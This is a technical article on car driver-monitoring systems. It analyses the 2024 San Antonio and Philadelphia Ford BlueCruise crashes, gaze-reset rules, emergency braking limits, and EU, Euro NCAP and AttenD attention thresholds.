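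The monitor also isn't designed to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate Ford feature checks variations in the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, so it works only when the driver is steering.

### San Antonio: six glances in five seconds

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving his Ford home to Houston on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V had stopped in his lane. Investigators couldn't establish why, though its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the Texas legal limit for driving. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph, about 5 mph over the speed limit, and killed the Honda's driver.

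The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for about 400 m, or 12 s at that speed. Another driver had changed lanes to avoid it about 5 to 15 s earlier.

The Ford's monitor alerted the driver 29 s and 8 s before impact. Each alert meant he had been looking away for at least 5 s. After the second, he looked back and forth between the screen and the road. The car saved his gaze zone five times a second for the last 5 s before impact, so each duration below is accurate to about 0.2 s. The last column is calculated from the durations and the reset rule.

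| Time before impact | Looking at | Duration | Timer at the end of the glance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 s | Centre screen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 s | Road | 0.4 s | 0 |
| 3.2 s | Centre screen | 1.6 s | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 s | Road | 0.4 s | 0 |
| 1.2 s | Centre screen | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| 0.2 s | Road | 0.2 s | 0 |

The timer may have started slightly higher, because the first glance could have begun before the recording did, but it never came near 5 s, so the car gave no alert. The software recorded the driver as attentive and not distracted throughout, with medium to high confidence.

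He had looked at the road for a total of 1 s in those 5 s, according to the analysis section of the NTSB report, and this matches the six durations. The factual section gives a maximum total of 0.4 s, which may be the longest single glance, mislabeled as a total.

By then it was probably too late to stop. Full braking at 7 m/s² takes about 80 m from 74.7 mph, so it has to begin 2.4 s before impact. A driver who needs 1.5 s to react therefore has to recognise the danger 3.9 s before impact, and the first of the three road glances began 3.6 s before impact. A driver who recognised the stopped car at that moment and braked fully 1.5 s later would still have hit it, but at about 26 mph. Reacting to the second glance would have made almost no difference.

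The best chance to avoid the crash came with the alert 8 s before impact, when the Honda was about 270 m ahead and in clear view. The alert prompted the driver to look up but couldn't indicate why. At that distance a stopped car is hard to tell from a moving one. The NTSB concluded that the main cue would have been the growth of the Honda's image in the driver's view. The image was growing about five times faster 3.6 s before impact than at 8 s. A driver who glanced up at the chime could have seen a car far ahead, assumed it was moving, and looked back at the screen. It is unknown whether this driver did so. He told police that he saw "a black thing, and that's about all".

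The monitor had therefore correctly detected the distraction twice in half a minute, the second time early enough to help, but it then treated the first brief glance at the road as a full recovery. If the software had kept a running probability of distraction, like the one Lam and Sastry proposed, that probability would already have been raised at the start of the last 5 s, and a 0.4 s glance would have lowered it only partly.

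The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for a total of 14 to 20 s in the last 30 s before impact. That seems too high, because the first alert came 29 s before impact and nearly all of the look away that triggered it happened before the 30 s began. Counting only the last 30 s gives at least 10 s, or a third of the time, while the car was covering 33 m every second.

The driver later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". He may have believed this, because each of his last three looks at the screen lasted less than 2 s, the maximum that US government guidelines recommend for a single glance at an in-car device.

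The NTSB attributes his distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise. He had bought the car new, driven it nearly 12,000 miles and understood how the system worked, and he kept returning to the screen after two alerts. The evidence is indirect, because he declined to be interviewed and drivers also look at navigation screens when steering themselves. But the explanation is plausible, because several studies that the NTSB cites found longer glances away from the road with Level 2 systems than in manual driving.

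### Philadelphia: a gaze that only seemed to be on the road

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was using hands-free BlueCruise on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing in the road, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car.

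The monitor had alerted the Ford driver once, 26 s before impact. For the last 5 s it recorded her as looking continuously at the windscreen and rated her attentive with high confidence. This was a more serious mistake than the one in San Antonio, where the software measured the driver's glances more or less correctly but applied a poor rule to them. In Philadelphia the measurement itself was probably wrong.

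A still image from the driver-facing camera, taken 2 s before impact, shows her holding what looks like a phone. Her phone records rule out a call or text message at that moment, but investigators couldn't examine the phone, so they say only that she was likely using it. They then tested the monitor in another 2022 Mach-E and found that when a person looked at a phone in the line of sight to the road, the software classed the gaze as on the road.

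The error occurs because a gaze camera estimates the direction of the driver's eyes, which is the same whether the driver is looking at a distant car or at a nearby object in front of it. Even a perfect measurement of direction would not prevent the error, so the software needs other evidence, such as a phone in the driver's hand.

Intoxication, as well as the phone, might explain why the driver failed to react. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol at the time was between 0.14 and 0.19 g/dL, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania law presumes impairment, and a blood test also found cannabis. A drunk driver can look straight at the road and still fail to respond, as some of the sober Volvo drivers did, so a better monitor might not have prevented this crash. The San Antonio crash is a stronger case for changing the monitor, because police found no sign that the Ford driver was intoxicated.

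The car's speed left the driver less time to react and increased the stopping distance. She could have seen the Elantra from at least 160 m away, which gave her about 5 s at 71 mph and would have given her nearly 8 s at 45 mph. A car just ahead of her had swerved round the stopped vehicles, so she may have had less time than that. At 72 mph the Ford needed about 74 m to stop with full braking, compared with 29 m at 45 mph.

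BlueCruise allowed this speed. Ford's optional Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control uses signs and map data to adjust the car's speed to the limit, but BlueCruise works without it. The NTSB inferred that the feature was off because the car was going more than 20 mph over the posted limit, and the feature permits at most 20 mph over. Even with the feature on, at its loosest tolerance, she could have driven through the work zone at 65 mph.

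### Why the car did not brake

A car that misjudges its driver can still prevent a crash if it detects the obstacle. The Mach-E had three functions that might have done so, but none helped.

| Function | Limitation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to traffic | Above 65 mph, doesn't slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving | Held its speed in both crashes |
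| Forward collision warning | Needs less certainty than braking does, but still has to detect a hazard | San Antonio: the driver recalled no alert. Philadelphia: the software requested a warning in the last 0.2 s |
| Automatic emergency braking | Needs the highest confidence score, 5 out of 5, from combined camera and radar data | The software never requested braking in either crash |

In San Antonio, the computer that stores BlueCruise's sensor data failed to record the crash, so nobody knows whether the car detected the Honda. Ford suggested that the computer had lost power. The NTSB doubted this, since the car's hazard lights were flashing afterwards.

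The data from the Philadelphia crash are better. Two seconds before impact, the car was tracking a moving vehicle in the next lane, probably the one that had just swerved. From 1.6 to 0.6 s before impact, it detected no vehicle ahead. At 0.4 s, it detected a stationary vehicle 15 m away, with a confidence score of 0. The camera never registered a threat, so this detection probably came from the radar alone. Full braking at that point would have slowed the car by only about 6 mph. The car's pedestrian detection, which might have responded to the man standing in the road, works only up to 50 mph.

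Ford told the investigators that it wouldn't expect current systems combining radar and cameras to brake for a stationary vehicle at high speed, in darkness and with other vehicles moving nearby. It said these limitations apply to the whole industry. The owner's manual is less clear. It says that the warning and braking functions work up to the car's top speed and can detect stationary vehicles, though they may perform worse at night. It doesn't say that cruise control ignores stationary vehicles above 65 mph.

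The exact threshold is uncertain. *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives it as 62 mph. Both Fords were travelling well above either figure.

### The trade-off against false braking

Ford chose this limit to avoid braking for things that aren't in the way. Radar is good at measuring the speed of moving objects, but speed can't distinguish a stopped car from a road sign, an overpass or a bridge support, because all of them are stationary. A fast car also has to start braking from further away, where sensor readings are less certain. If it brakes hard for an overpass, the car behind may hit it.

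Stopped cars are rare, which makes the problem worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car passes 10 harmless fixed objects per mile and meets a stopped car in its lane once every 100,000 miles, or once per million harmless objects. If the sensors detect every stopped car but also misidentify 1 in 10,000 harmless objects as a stopped car, there are 100 false detections for every real one, and the car would brake for nothing once every 1,000 miles.

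Each detection then has about a 1% chance of being real, far below the 20% threshold given earlier for a hard stop. To reach 20%, the sensors would have to wrongly flag no more than 1 in 250,000 harmless objects, and the car would still stop needlessly once every 25,000 miles.

This is a reasonable argument against braking hard on weak evidence. It is a less convincing reason for cruise control to do nothing, since a false alarm does much less harm if the car only eases off the accelerator. Frequent slowing would still annoy drivers and the people behind them.

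Hands-free BlueCruise works at up to 80 mph, on roads where people commonly drive faster than 65. At those speeds cruise control won't slow for a car that was already stationary when the sensors first detected it, and Ford says emergency braking can't be relied on to do so at night. The driver then has to notice the stopped car unaided, while using a feature that makes it easier to stop paying attention. A lower top speed for hands-free driving would avoid this, though drivers would like it less.

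Safety tests gave little sign of the problem. When Ford built these cars, the US government used a stopped car to test automatic braking at up to 25 mph and collision warnings at up to 45 mph. The European tests went up to about 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in all of them.

From September 2029, a US standard will require most new cars to brake automatically and avoid hitting a stopped car at up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and 90 mph, the brakes only have to activate, but that could still make a crash much less dangerous. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph that began braking hard 146 feet (44 m) from a stopped car would hit it at about 39 mph. It cites a study that puts the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

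### When both estimates are wrong

The threshold rule used so far treats the hazard as certain, but in these crashes it was uncertain too. Let h be the probability that there really is a stopped car ahead, and let p again be the probability that the driver won't react in time. The car is needed only if both are true, so stepping in is worthwhile when

h × p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Suppose the sensors give h = 0.3. If the monitor classifies the driver as attentive, with p = 0.02, the product is 0.006, which is above the 0.002 threshold for a chime but far below the 0.2 threshold for a hard stop. If the monitor correctly classifies the driver as distracted, with p = 0.8, the product is 0.24 and the car should brake.

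A design that combines the two estimates could brake on weaker sensor evidence when that is most needed, but if it misjudged the driver, it would also misjudge when to brake. Yiqi Gao's Berkeley controller, which took over sooner when the driver was distracted, would have waited longer in both crashes if it had relied on Ford's monitor.

Better driver monitoring wouldn't have made the Ford brake for the Elantra, because a confidence score of 0 means that h, and therefore the product, was close to zero. But a driver monitor can act even when the car detects no obstacle. If the San Antonio software had kept count of the driver's glances, it could have continued the alerts after the first brief look up and then slowed the car. Either action would have helped, regardless of what was ahead. European test rules already count short glances away, and a later section applies them to this crash.

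The driver and the car are not independent safeguards. A quiet motorway at night leads drivers to expect nothing in their lane, and darkness and high speed also make a stopped car harder for the sensors to confirm. Suppose the driver and the car each failed to respond to 1 stopped car in 10. Both would fail 1 time in 100 if their failures were unrelated, and 1 time in 10 if they always failed on the same occasions. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, and it would be higher among drivers who expect the car to brake, as many did in the Volvo experiments.

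### What the regulator has asked Ford

NHTSA began investigating BlueCruise in April 2024 after learning of the two crashes. In January 2025 it moved to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, covering an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024. By then it had found four more frontal collisions in which a Ford hit a slow or stopped vehicle or another object in its lane. Two involved Mach-Es with BlueCruise and two involved Ford models with a hands-on system. Some owners also reported that cruise control had failed to slow for a slow or stopped car, so they had to brake hard or the car's emergency braking activated.

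NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025), sent to Ford in June, asks for the engineering reasons behind any limit on braking that depends on speed or type of hazard, and for the other thresholds Ford considered. It also asks how lighting, closing speed and working tail lights affect the system. Other questions cover how the position of the driver's hands affects their ability to intervene, how the monitor assesses engagement, and how well owners' expectations match what the system can do.

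Ford was slow to learn of the crashes. It found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later when federal investigators contacted it. The data its cars send Ford don't include airbag deployments.

Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 incidents involving Level 2 systems to the regulator, while Tesla reported 2,439, about 85% of the total. Tesla learned of most of its incidents from data sent by the cars. The NTSB concluded that the national database probably misses many crashes. These gaps also make driver monitors harder to improve, because a manufacturer can't work out how often its software rates a driver attentive just before a crash if it doesn't know about the crashes.

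### Probable causes and recommendations

The NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of each crash. It found that the San Antonio driver failed to respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation screen, and that the distraction stemmed from overreliance on BlueCruise. It also found that the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed to the crash, as did the Honda's position in the lane, which may have resulted from its driver's impairment.

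The NTSB blamed the Philadelphia crash on the driver's impairment from alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and on distraction, probably by a phone. It attributed the distraction to the driver's overreliance on the automation and misuse of it. The contributing factors were the driver's speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limit feature properly with BlueCruise.

Neither statement of probable cause mentions the driver monitor, although the findings criticise it in both crashes. The omission seems fair for Philadelphia, where alcohol alone might explain the driver's failure to respond. In San Antonio the monitor's reset rule had a more direct role, since it prevented any alert in the last 5 s before the collision. But an alert then would probably have come too late to prevent the collision, so the monitor's larger fault was ending the second alert so easily.

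The NTSB also gave Ford some credit. BlueCruise uses a camera to check the driver's gaze, while some earlier Level 2 systems checked only for force on the steering wheel. Its hands-free mode works only on suitable roads. Two independent ratings had placed BlueCruise ahead of many rivals.

The recommendations to Ford apply to new vehicles, so they would do nothing for the cars already on the road. The NTSB asked Ford to change its monitor to:

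- warn drivers about short glances away that add up over a longer period
- distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in the line of sight
- time its alerts to keep the driver's eyes off the road as briefly as possible

It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, because drivers can currently turn it off, and to set tighter speed tolerances that account for what the system can do and how complex the road is.

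The NTSB told the regulator that the same three changes to driver monitoring should be mandatory in all new cars with Level 2 systems. It also wants these cars to record data on the automation and to notify the manufacturer after a crash. It asked the US Department of Transportation for design guidelines, including top speeds for automation that reflect what the whole system can handle. Its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said in a statement (NTSB, 2026) that manufacturers and regulators must make sure these technologies keep all road users safe.

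The NTSB cannot force anyone to follow its advice. Its new request for data recording replaces similar ones from 2017 that the government had not carried out. The report already lists the response as unacceptable, and lists the request for better driver monitoring as awaiting a response.

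## Hand and glance rules in cars on sale

The first Level 2 cars checked whether the driver's hands were on the wheel. A sensor in the steering column measures how hard the driver turns the wheel, and if it detects no force for a while, the car tells the driver to take hold. Ford's hands-on version of BlueCruise still does this, and also uses a camera. According to the NTSB, it shows a first visual warning after 15 s without force on the wheel, followed by stronger ones. At 30 m/s, the car covers 450 m before the first warning.

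Turning force is weak evidence that a driver is holding the wheel, and weaker evidence that they are watching the road. Two hands resting evenly on either side of the wheel push it in opposite directions, and the forces cancel out. An attentive driver can then get needless reminders to hold the wheel on a straight motorway while the car steers. In a month-long IIHS study of 14 people driving a Tesla, published in 2024, about half of the reminders came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel.

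The sensor also can't detect when drivers have their hands on the wheel but are looking elsewhere. After a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, in which the driver of a Level 2 car had been playing a game on his phone, the NTSB repeated an earlier request to six carmakers to stop relying on wheel force alone. The agency rates five of their responses as acceptable and the sixth as unacceptable. Some drivers also defeat monitors on purpose.

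### Tesla's recall

Tesla relied mainly on steering force for years before it also began using a camera inside the car. In December 2023 it recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all of its cars on US roads, to make sure drivers paid attention while using Autopilot. The remedy was a software update that made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when the driver switched on automatic steering, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

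In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether this remedy was enough, because cars that had received the update were still crashing. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse that part.

The complaints continued in 2026. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that on 10 September Raja Krishnamoorthi, a member of Congress from Illinois, called on the government to act on drivers sleeping in Teslas. He cited an NBC News report of 43 videos appearing to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. He also asked whether NHTSA had evaluated how Tesla's safeguards work when something blocks the cabin camera or the driver wears sunglasses or a hat.

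Forty-three videos can't show how common this is among millions of cars, or whether the car eventually woke the driver or stopped. But each genuine video records a miss that lasted long enough for somebody to film it. Tesla says that Autopilot and Full Self-Driving both require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel, while many Tesla drivers say the systems let them take their hands off for long periods. NHTSA has two other open investigations into Full Self-Driving, mostly into how the software drives. One covers 3.2 million cars and is about whether the system fails to detect problems or warn drivers in poor visibility. The other covers 2.9 million cars and follows more than 50 reports of traffic violations.

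### The EU's distraction warning

Since July 2026 every new car in the European Union has had to warn a distracted driver. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) set the technical rules, which cover only one kind of distraction, looking down for too long. The car has to detect when the driver's gaze falls in a zone that begins 30 degrees below eye level. The zone excludes the windows and a 10-degree border around them, though a carmaker may include these areas. On a screen 75 cm in front of the driver's eyes, only the part more than 43 cm below eye level has to be in the zone.

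At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn the driver after at most 3.5 s of looking into that zone. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 s. A driver looking down at 49 km/h can therefore travel 82 m before the warning, compared with 49 m at 50 km/h. Conditions that make the eyes harder to track can add another 1.5 s.

The rule doesn't require cars to add up repeated short glances, but a brief glance out of the zone and back must not reset the count. Each carmaker decides how brief, with a minimum of 0.05 s, roughly the length of a single eye movement. A phone held at the top of the steering wheel, as in the Philadelphia crash, would probably fall in the border around the windscreen, where the rule doesn't apply.

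Drivers can switch the warning off, but it comes back on when they next start the car. A carmaker may also suspend it while a Level 2 system is running, provided that system has "an appropriate driver monitoring system". The annexes don't define "appropriate". UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, partly fills that gap in countries that apply it by requiring driver-assistance systems to check the driver's hands and gaze, and to escalate their warnings if the driver stays disengaged. The EU warning may also spread beyond the EU, since GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations, lists a UN version adopted in March 2026.

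### Euro NCAP's glance limits

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe their star ratings, has criteria that go further than the law. Carmakers don't have to meet them, but a car that does badly loses points. Driver monitoring is now worth up to 25 points, compared with two before 2026, according to Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four pronged shake*.

The July 2026 version of Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) defines a long distraction as a single look away from the road lasting 3 to 4 s, with the carmaker choosing the exact limit. A short distraction is multiple glances away that add up to 10 s within 30 s. A third category covers looking at a phone, with separate points for harder cases such as a phone held near the top of the wheel. The tests do not cover a phone held directly in the driver's view of the road.

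According to the NTSB, the count of short glances resets under Euro NCAP's October 2025 protocol when the driver looks at the road for 2 s. rebedy's online notes, *EURONCAP 3 2022 Safe Driving*, give the same figure for an earlier version. The July 2026 protocol gives no number and instead treats the distraction as over when the driver has looked at the road long enough to interpret the situation fully. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), testers use whatever reset time the carmaker declares. A carmaker could therefore declare less than 2 s, though it would have to justify the design in a dossier.

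The same bulletin describes how laboratories check the carmaker's claims. A test driver looks away in prescribed ways, sometimes turning the head and sometimes moving only the eyes. Euro NCAP randomly picks half of the places where the driver looks. It also makes the driver wear an accessory such as a cap, dark sunglasses or a face mask. If the system can't detect the eyes through dark sunglasses, it can still pass by alerting the driver within 10 s that it isn't working.

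### Warning and braking earlier for a distracted driver

Euro NCAP also awards points to cars that use their estimate of the driver's attention to change how they respond to hazards. To earn these points, a car must trigger its collision warning or automatic braking at least 0.2 s earlier for a distracted driver than for an attentive one. It must switch to this more sensitive setting within 1 s of the driver looking away. After a short glance, it must keep the setting on until the driver has looked back at the road for at least 1 s.

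A gain of 0.2 s can prevent a crash. Suppose a car travelling at 80 km/h can brake at 7 m/s². If it starts braking 1.4 s before it would reach a stopped car, it hits that car at about 27 km/h. If it starts at 1.6 s, it just stops in time.

The scoring gives 9.5 of the 15 points for distraction and phone use to earlier braking and stronger lane support, and 5.5 to warnings. Checking the mirrors and speedometer is part of driving, so when a driver looks at one for too long, warnings earn no points and only earlier braking and stronger lane support count. This is sensible, because those changes don't affect an attentive driver unless a hazard appears, whereas a chime annoys them each time.

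Lane support must keep a distracted driver from leaving the lane, but it may reduce or suppress its corrections for an attentive one. An attentive driver could then cross a line to give a cyclist room without feeling a tug on the wheel. But the car would also relax its safeguards for drivers like those on the Volvo test track, who faced the obstacle and still hit it.

The 0.2 s requirement also specifies only the difference between the two settings, so a carmaker could in principle meet it by braking later for attentive drivers. The protocol lets carmakers have crash avoidance tested in the distracted setting, so they have little reason to improve the setting for attentive drivers.

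Another provision weakens the warnings in cars that offer both warnings and earlier intervention. The carmaker may let the driver silence distraction warnings for the rest of the journey by acknowledging the first one, though the earlier braking stays on. This should reduce complaints, but a driver who dismisses a chime at the start of a four-hour trip gets no more reminders to look up.

### Extra rules when the car is steering

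Euro NCAP grades Level 2 systems separately, under its *Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026). Cars that sense hands only through steering force get none of the five points for hands-on monitoring. To earn points for monitoring the driver's eyes, a car must switch off the assistance within 10 s if something blocks the driver camera. Knowing that a car meets this condition would answer part of Krishnamoorthi's question about blocked cameras.

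If a system scores higher for assisting the driver than for keeping the driver engaged, the protocol counts only the lower score. It also scores the system's name, giving 10 points if the name contains "assist", five if it is neutral, and none if it contains "auto" or "pilot".

In one respect the rules are looser when the car is steering. A carmaker may raise the limit for a single long look away from the road by half, for example from 3 s to 4.5 s, as long as the stricter limit returns in at least one demanding situation, such as when pedestrians are present or the gap to the car ahead is short. This makes the system less annoying on an empty motorway, but it relies on the car recognising demanding situations, and neither Ford recognised a stopped car in time.

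Four bonus points go to systems that lock the driver out for the rest of the journey after three distractions within 30 minutes. This part is capped at 20 points, so a car that already has full marks gains nothing from the lock-out.

The United States has no federal standard for driver monitoring, and the main pressure on carmakers comes from IIHS ratings. These cover how accurately a Level 2 system tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects an object like a phone in the driver's hand, and whether drivers can trick its hands-on check. In the first round of ratings in March 2024, 11 of 14 systems got the lowest grade and none got the highest.

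### AttenD's store of attention

The rules so far measure how long the driver looks away and specify when to reset the count. AttenD, the time buffer mentioned earlier, does both with one number, which represents how much recent information about the road the driver still has. Katja Kircher, Christer Ahlström and colleagues published it in 2009.

The buffer holds 2 s when full, and drains and refills at one second per second. Refilling starts after 0.1 s, because the driver needs a moment to refocus their eyes and return their attention to the traffic. Glances at the mirrors or speedometer don't drain the buffer for the first second. When the buffer is empty, the car considers the driver distracted and can warn them.

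Suppose a driver changes the temperature with three one-second glances at the screen, looking up for half a second between them. The first glance reduces the store from 2.0 s to 1.0 s, and looking up brings it back to 1.4 s. The second glance reduces it to 0.4 s, and looking up brings it back to 0.8 s. The store runs out 0.8 s into the third glance. Ford's timer would have restarted from zero at each glance and never passed 1 s.

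The rules differ in what they tolerate:

| Rule | Limit for one long look | Repeated short looks | What clears the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise, 2022 car | 5 s | Not counted | 0.2 s on the road |
| EU warning, from 50 km/h | 3.5 s, low glances only | Not counted | A look elsewhere longer than the carmaker's tolerance |
| Euro NCAP | 3 to 4 s | 10 s within 30 s | A time the carmaker declares (2 s in earlier versions) |
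| AttenD | 2 s | Drain the store | 2.1 s on the road refills an empty store |

A driver who repeatedly looks down for 4.9 s and up for 0.2 s is looking away 96% of the time but never triggers Ford's monitor. AttenD and Euro NCAP's limit for long looks would both catch this driver on the first look down. They differ in milder cases. Someone who repeatedly looks down for 1 s and up for 1.9 s refills AttenD's store completely each time, but reaches Euro NCAP's limit of 10 s in total looking away after 27 s, if the reset time is 2 s. AttenD requires drivers to look at the road only slightly more than half the time, and Euro NCAP about two thirds of the time.

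AttenD treats all road glances alike. Its successor, AttenD2.0, by Ahlström, Georgoulas and Kircher, adapts its demands on the driver to the situation. Near a slip road, for example, the driver has to check the sides and mirrors more, and at low speed the speedometer matters less. The researchers have demonstrated it with 16 bus drivers in a simulator. In a car it would need reliable information about the road ahead, perhaps from digital maps. NHTSA describes another design that also checks for gaze fixed too narrowly on the centre of the road.

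### The San Antonio glances under each rule

Ford's monitor gave no alert in the last 5 s before the San Antonio crash, but AttenD would have responded differently. The table assumes that AttenD's store was full when the recording began, the most favourable assumption for the driver.

| Time before impact | Looking at | Duration | AttenD's store at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 s | Centre screen | 1.4 s | 0.6 |
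| 3.6 s | Road | 0.4 s | 0.9 |
| 3.2 s | Centre screen | 1.6 s | 0 (empty 2.3 s before impact) |
| 1.6 s | Road | 0.4 s | 0.3 |
| 1.2 s | Centre screen | 1.0 s | 0 |
| 0.2 s | Road | 0.2 s | 0.1 |

The alert would have come 2.3 s before impact at the latest. A driver who needed 1.5 s to react would have had 0.8 s left to brake and hit the Honda at about 61 mph instead of 75. If the store had been only a quarter full at the start, the alert would have come 4.5 s before impact, giving a driver who recognised the danger at once enough time to stop. The store's real level is unknown because the car didn't record how long the driver looked at the road after the alert 8 s before impact.

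AttenD would also have sounded at least 3 s before each of Ford's two chimes. Its second alert would have come about 11 s before impact, when the Honda was about 370 m away and had just come into view.

Euro NCAP's 10 s limit is harder to apply. The NTSB estimated that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 s of the last 30 s, which is clearly over the limit. Even without that estimate, each of the two chimes followed at least 5 s of looking away, and both looks fell within one 30 s window, so the total reached 10 s by the second chime at the latest, 8 s before impact.

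But a single 2 s look at the road would have reset the count to zero, erasing the first of those looks, and the driver had about 16 s to make one between the first chime and the start of the second long look. After such a reset, the count would have been 5 s at the second chime and about 9 s on impact, plus any glances away in the 3 s with no record. So the rule might not have given a warning in the last 5 s, although the limit for long looks would have triggered at least a second before each of Ford's chimes.

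The more useful effect of a 2 s reset is that it makes the driver look at the road for longer after an alert, which gives him a much better chance of noticing that the car ahead is not moving. If the second alert had continued until he had looked at the road for 2 s, for example from 7 s to 5 s before impact, the Honda's image would have grown by 40% while he watched. It grew by about 12% during his actual 0.4 s glance, which began 3.6 s before impact.

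The EU warning would probably not have helped at the end. If the carmaker had set a 0.5 s tolerance for brief glances up, and the screen was low enough to count, the three looks would have totalled 3.5 s only 0.7 s before impact. With a 0.05 s tolerance, they would never have reached that total.

Euro NCAP's earlier braking would have made no difference either. The driver's glances at the road were too short to end the sensitive setting, so the Ford would have been ready to brake 0.2 s sooner for most of the last 4 s, but it never requested braking.

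### Evidence that monitoring works

A European Commission study of distraction thresholds found that looking away from the road for more than 2 s appears to increase the risk of a crash significantly, although some researchers recommend a limit of 1.6 s. Alerts don't always prevent a crash. In the Volvo experiments, more than a quarter of the drivers who got reminders still hit the obstacle.

Drivers also adapt to the reminders. In the IIHS study of Tesla drivers, participants learned how the alerts worked and, over the weeks, became more likely to look away or let go of the wheel around the time of an alert. A system that counts responses will classify drivers as compliant if they answer each reminder promptly, even if they then go back to their phones. The EU rule has applied to all new cars for only five months, so it is too early to measure its effect in crash statistics.

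Stricter rules cause more false alarms. *Exploratory Development of Algorithms for Determining Driver Attention Status* tested four designs with a buffer like AttenD's on video of 24 people driving normally. As a design got better at detecting very distracted drivers, it got worse at recognising attentive ones. The best of the four used the driver's exact glance locations and the car's speed.

It is hard for cameras to tell exactly where a driver is looking. *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026), by the driver-monitor supplier Seeing Machines, points out that the places a driver should look are often close to the places they shouldn't. A system that can't tell a glance at the speedometer from a glance at a phone held beside it has to apply the 3 s limit to both, so it will warn drivers more often when they are only checking their speed. The company has an interest in selling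 more accurate cameras, but the argument is sound.

Regulators have tried to limit annoying alerts. The EU rule requires carmakers to keep false alarms to a minimum in real driving. Euro NCAP tests each car on public roads, and the driver notes every needless alert, such as a distraction warning that sounds while they are watching the road. It can withhold points for serious problems. It also gives no monitoring points to a car whose driver can switch the system off with one quick button press. Annoyed owners will need a few more steps to silence the alerts, and the surveys of drivers who turn off other safety features suggest that some owners will take those steps.

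### The Comma inquiry

These rules and ratings apply to cars as the manufacturers sell them, but some owners add automation later. In September 2026 NHTSA began investigating Comma, which sells a device that adds automated steering and speed control to more than 350 models from 27 carmakers. TechRadar's *Comma’s self-driving car kit faces federal probe* reports that the device is in over 30,000 vehicles. NHTSA knows of five crashes involving it, two of which reportedly killed three people in total. In some of the crashes, the cars reportedly hit stopped or slow-moving vehicles in their own lane, as the two Fords did.

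We can't tell from five crashes whether the device is more dangerous than a carmaker's own system unless we know how far people have driven with it, and the crashes don't show what the drivers were looking at. Comma's device uses its own driver-facing camera and software to determine when to warn the driver, so an owner who installs it no longer depends on the glance limits the carmaker chose for its Level 2 system.

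## Handing control back to a driver who has been looking away

Under conditional automation (Level 3) the driver may read or watch a film while the car drives, so a long look away from the road no longer means that anything is wrong. The car instead has to judge whether the driver could take over, and how soon. When it approaches something it can't handle, such as a closed lane, it issues a takeover request, and the handover goes roughly like this:

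1. The driver notices the request and looks up.
2. Hands go to the wheel and feet to the pedals.
3. The driver works out what is around the car and what it is doing.
4. The driver chooses what to do, then brakes or steers.
5. If the driver doesn't respond, the car carries out a fallback stop.

Nothing forces the driver to finish step 3 before starting step 4.

### Hands first, understanding later

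The times below come from several experiments, and the last column assumes a speed of 30 m/s. The last three times are measured from when a person starts watching the road, about half a second after the request.

| What has happened | Typical time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes have left the other task | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Hands are on the wheel | 1.5 s | 45 m |
| Driver first brakes or steers | 2.7 s | 82 m |
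| Driver has checked the mirrors | 3 s | 90 m |
| Person knows how many cars are nearby | 7 s | 210 m |
| Person knows where they are | up to 12 s | 360 m |
| Person can judge their relative speeds | 20 s or more | 600 m |

The 2.7 s average take-over time comes from Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), who pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s, and the slowest drivers had a 60 s countdown and no reason to hurry.

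Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiments:

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Traffic around the car | +0.49 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of by sight alone | −1.41 s |

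The results for closed eyes, for traffic, and for sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of a handheld device is better supported, and a car could respond to it because a cabin camera can often detect a phone. At 30 m/s, a takeover request made 1.33 s earlier comes 40 m farther back on the road.

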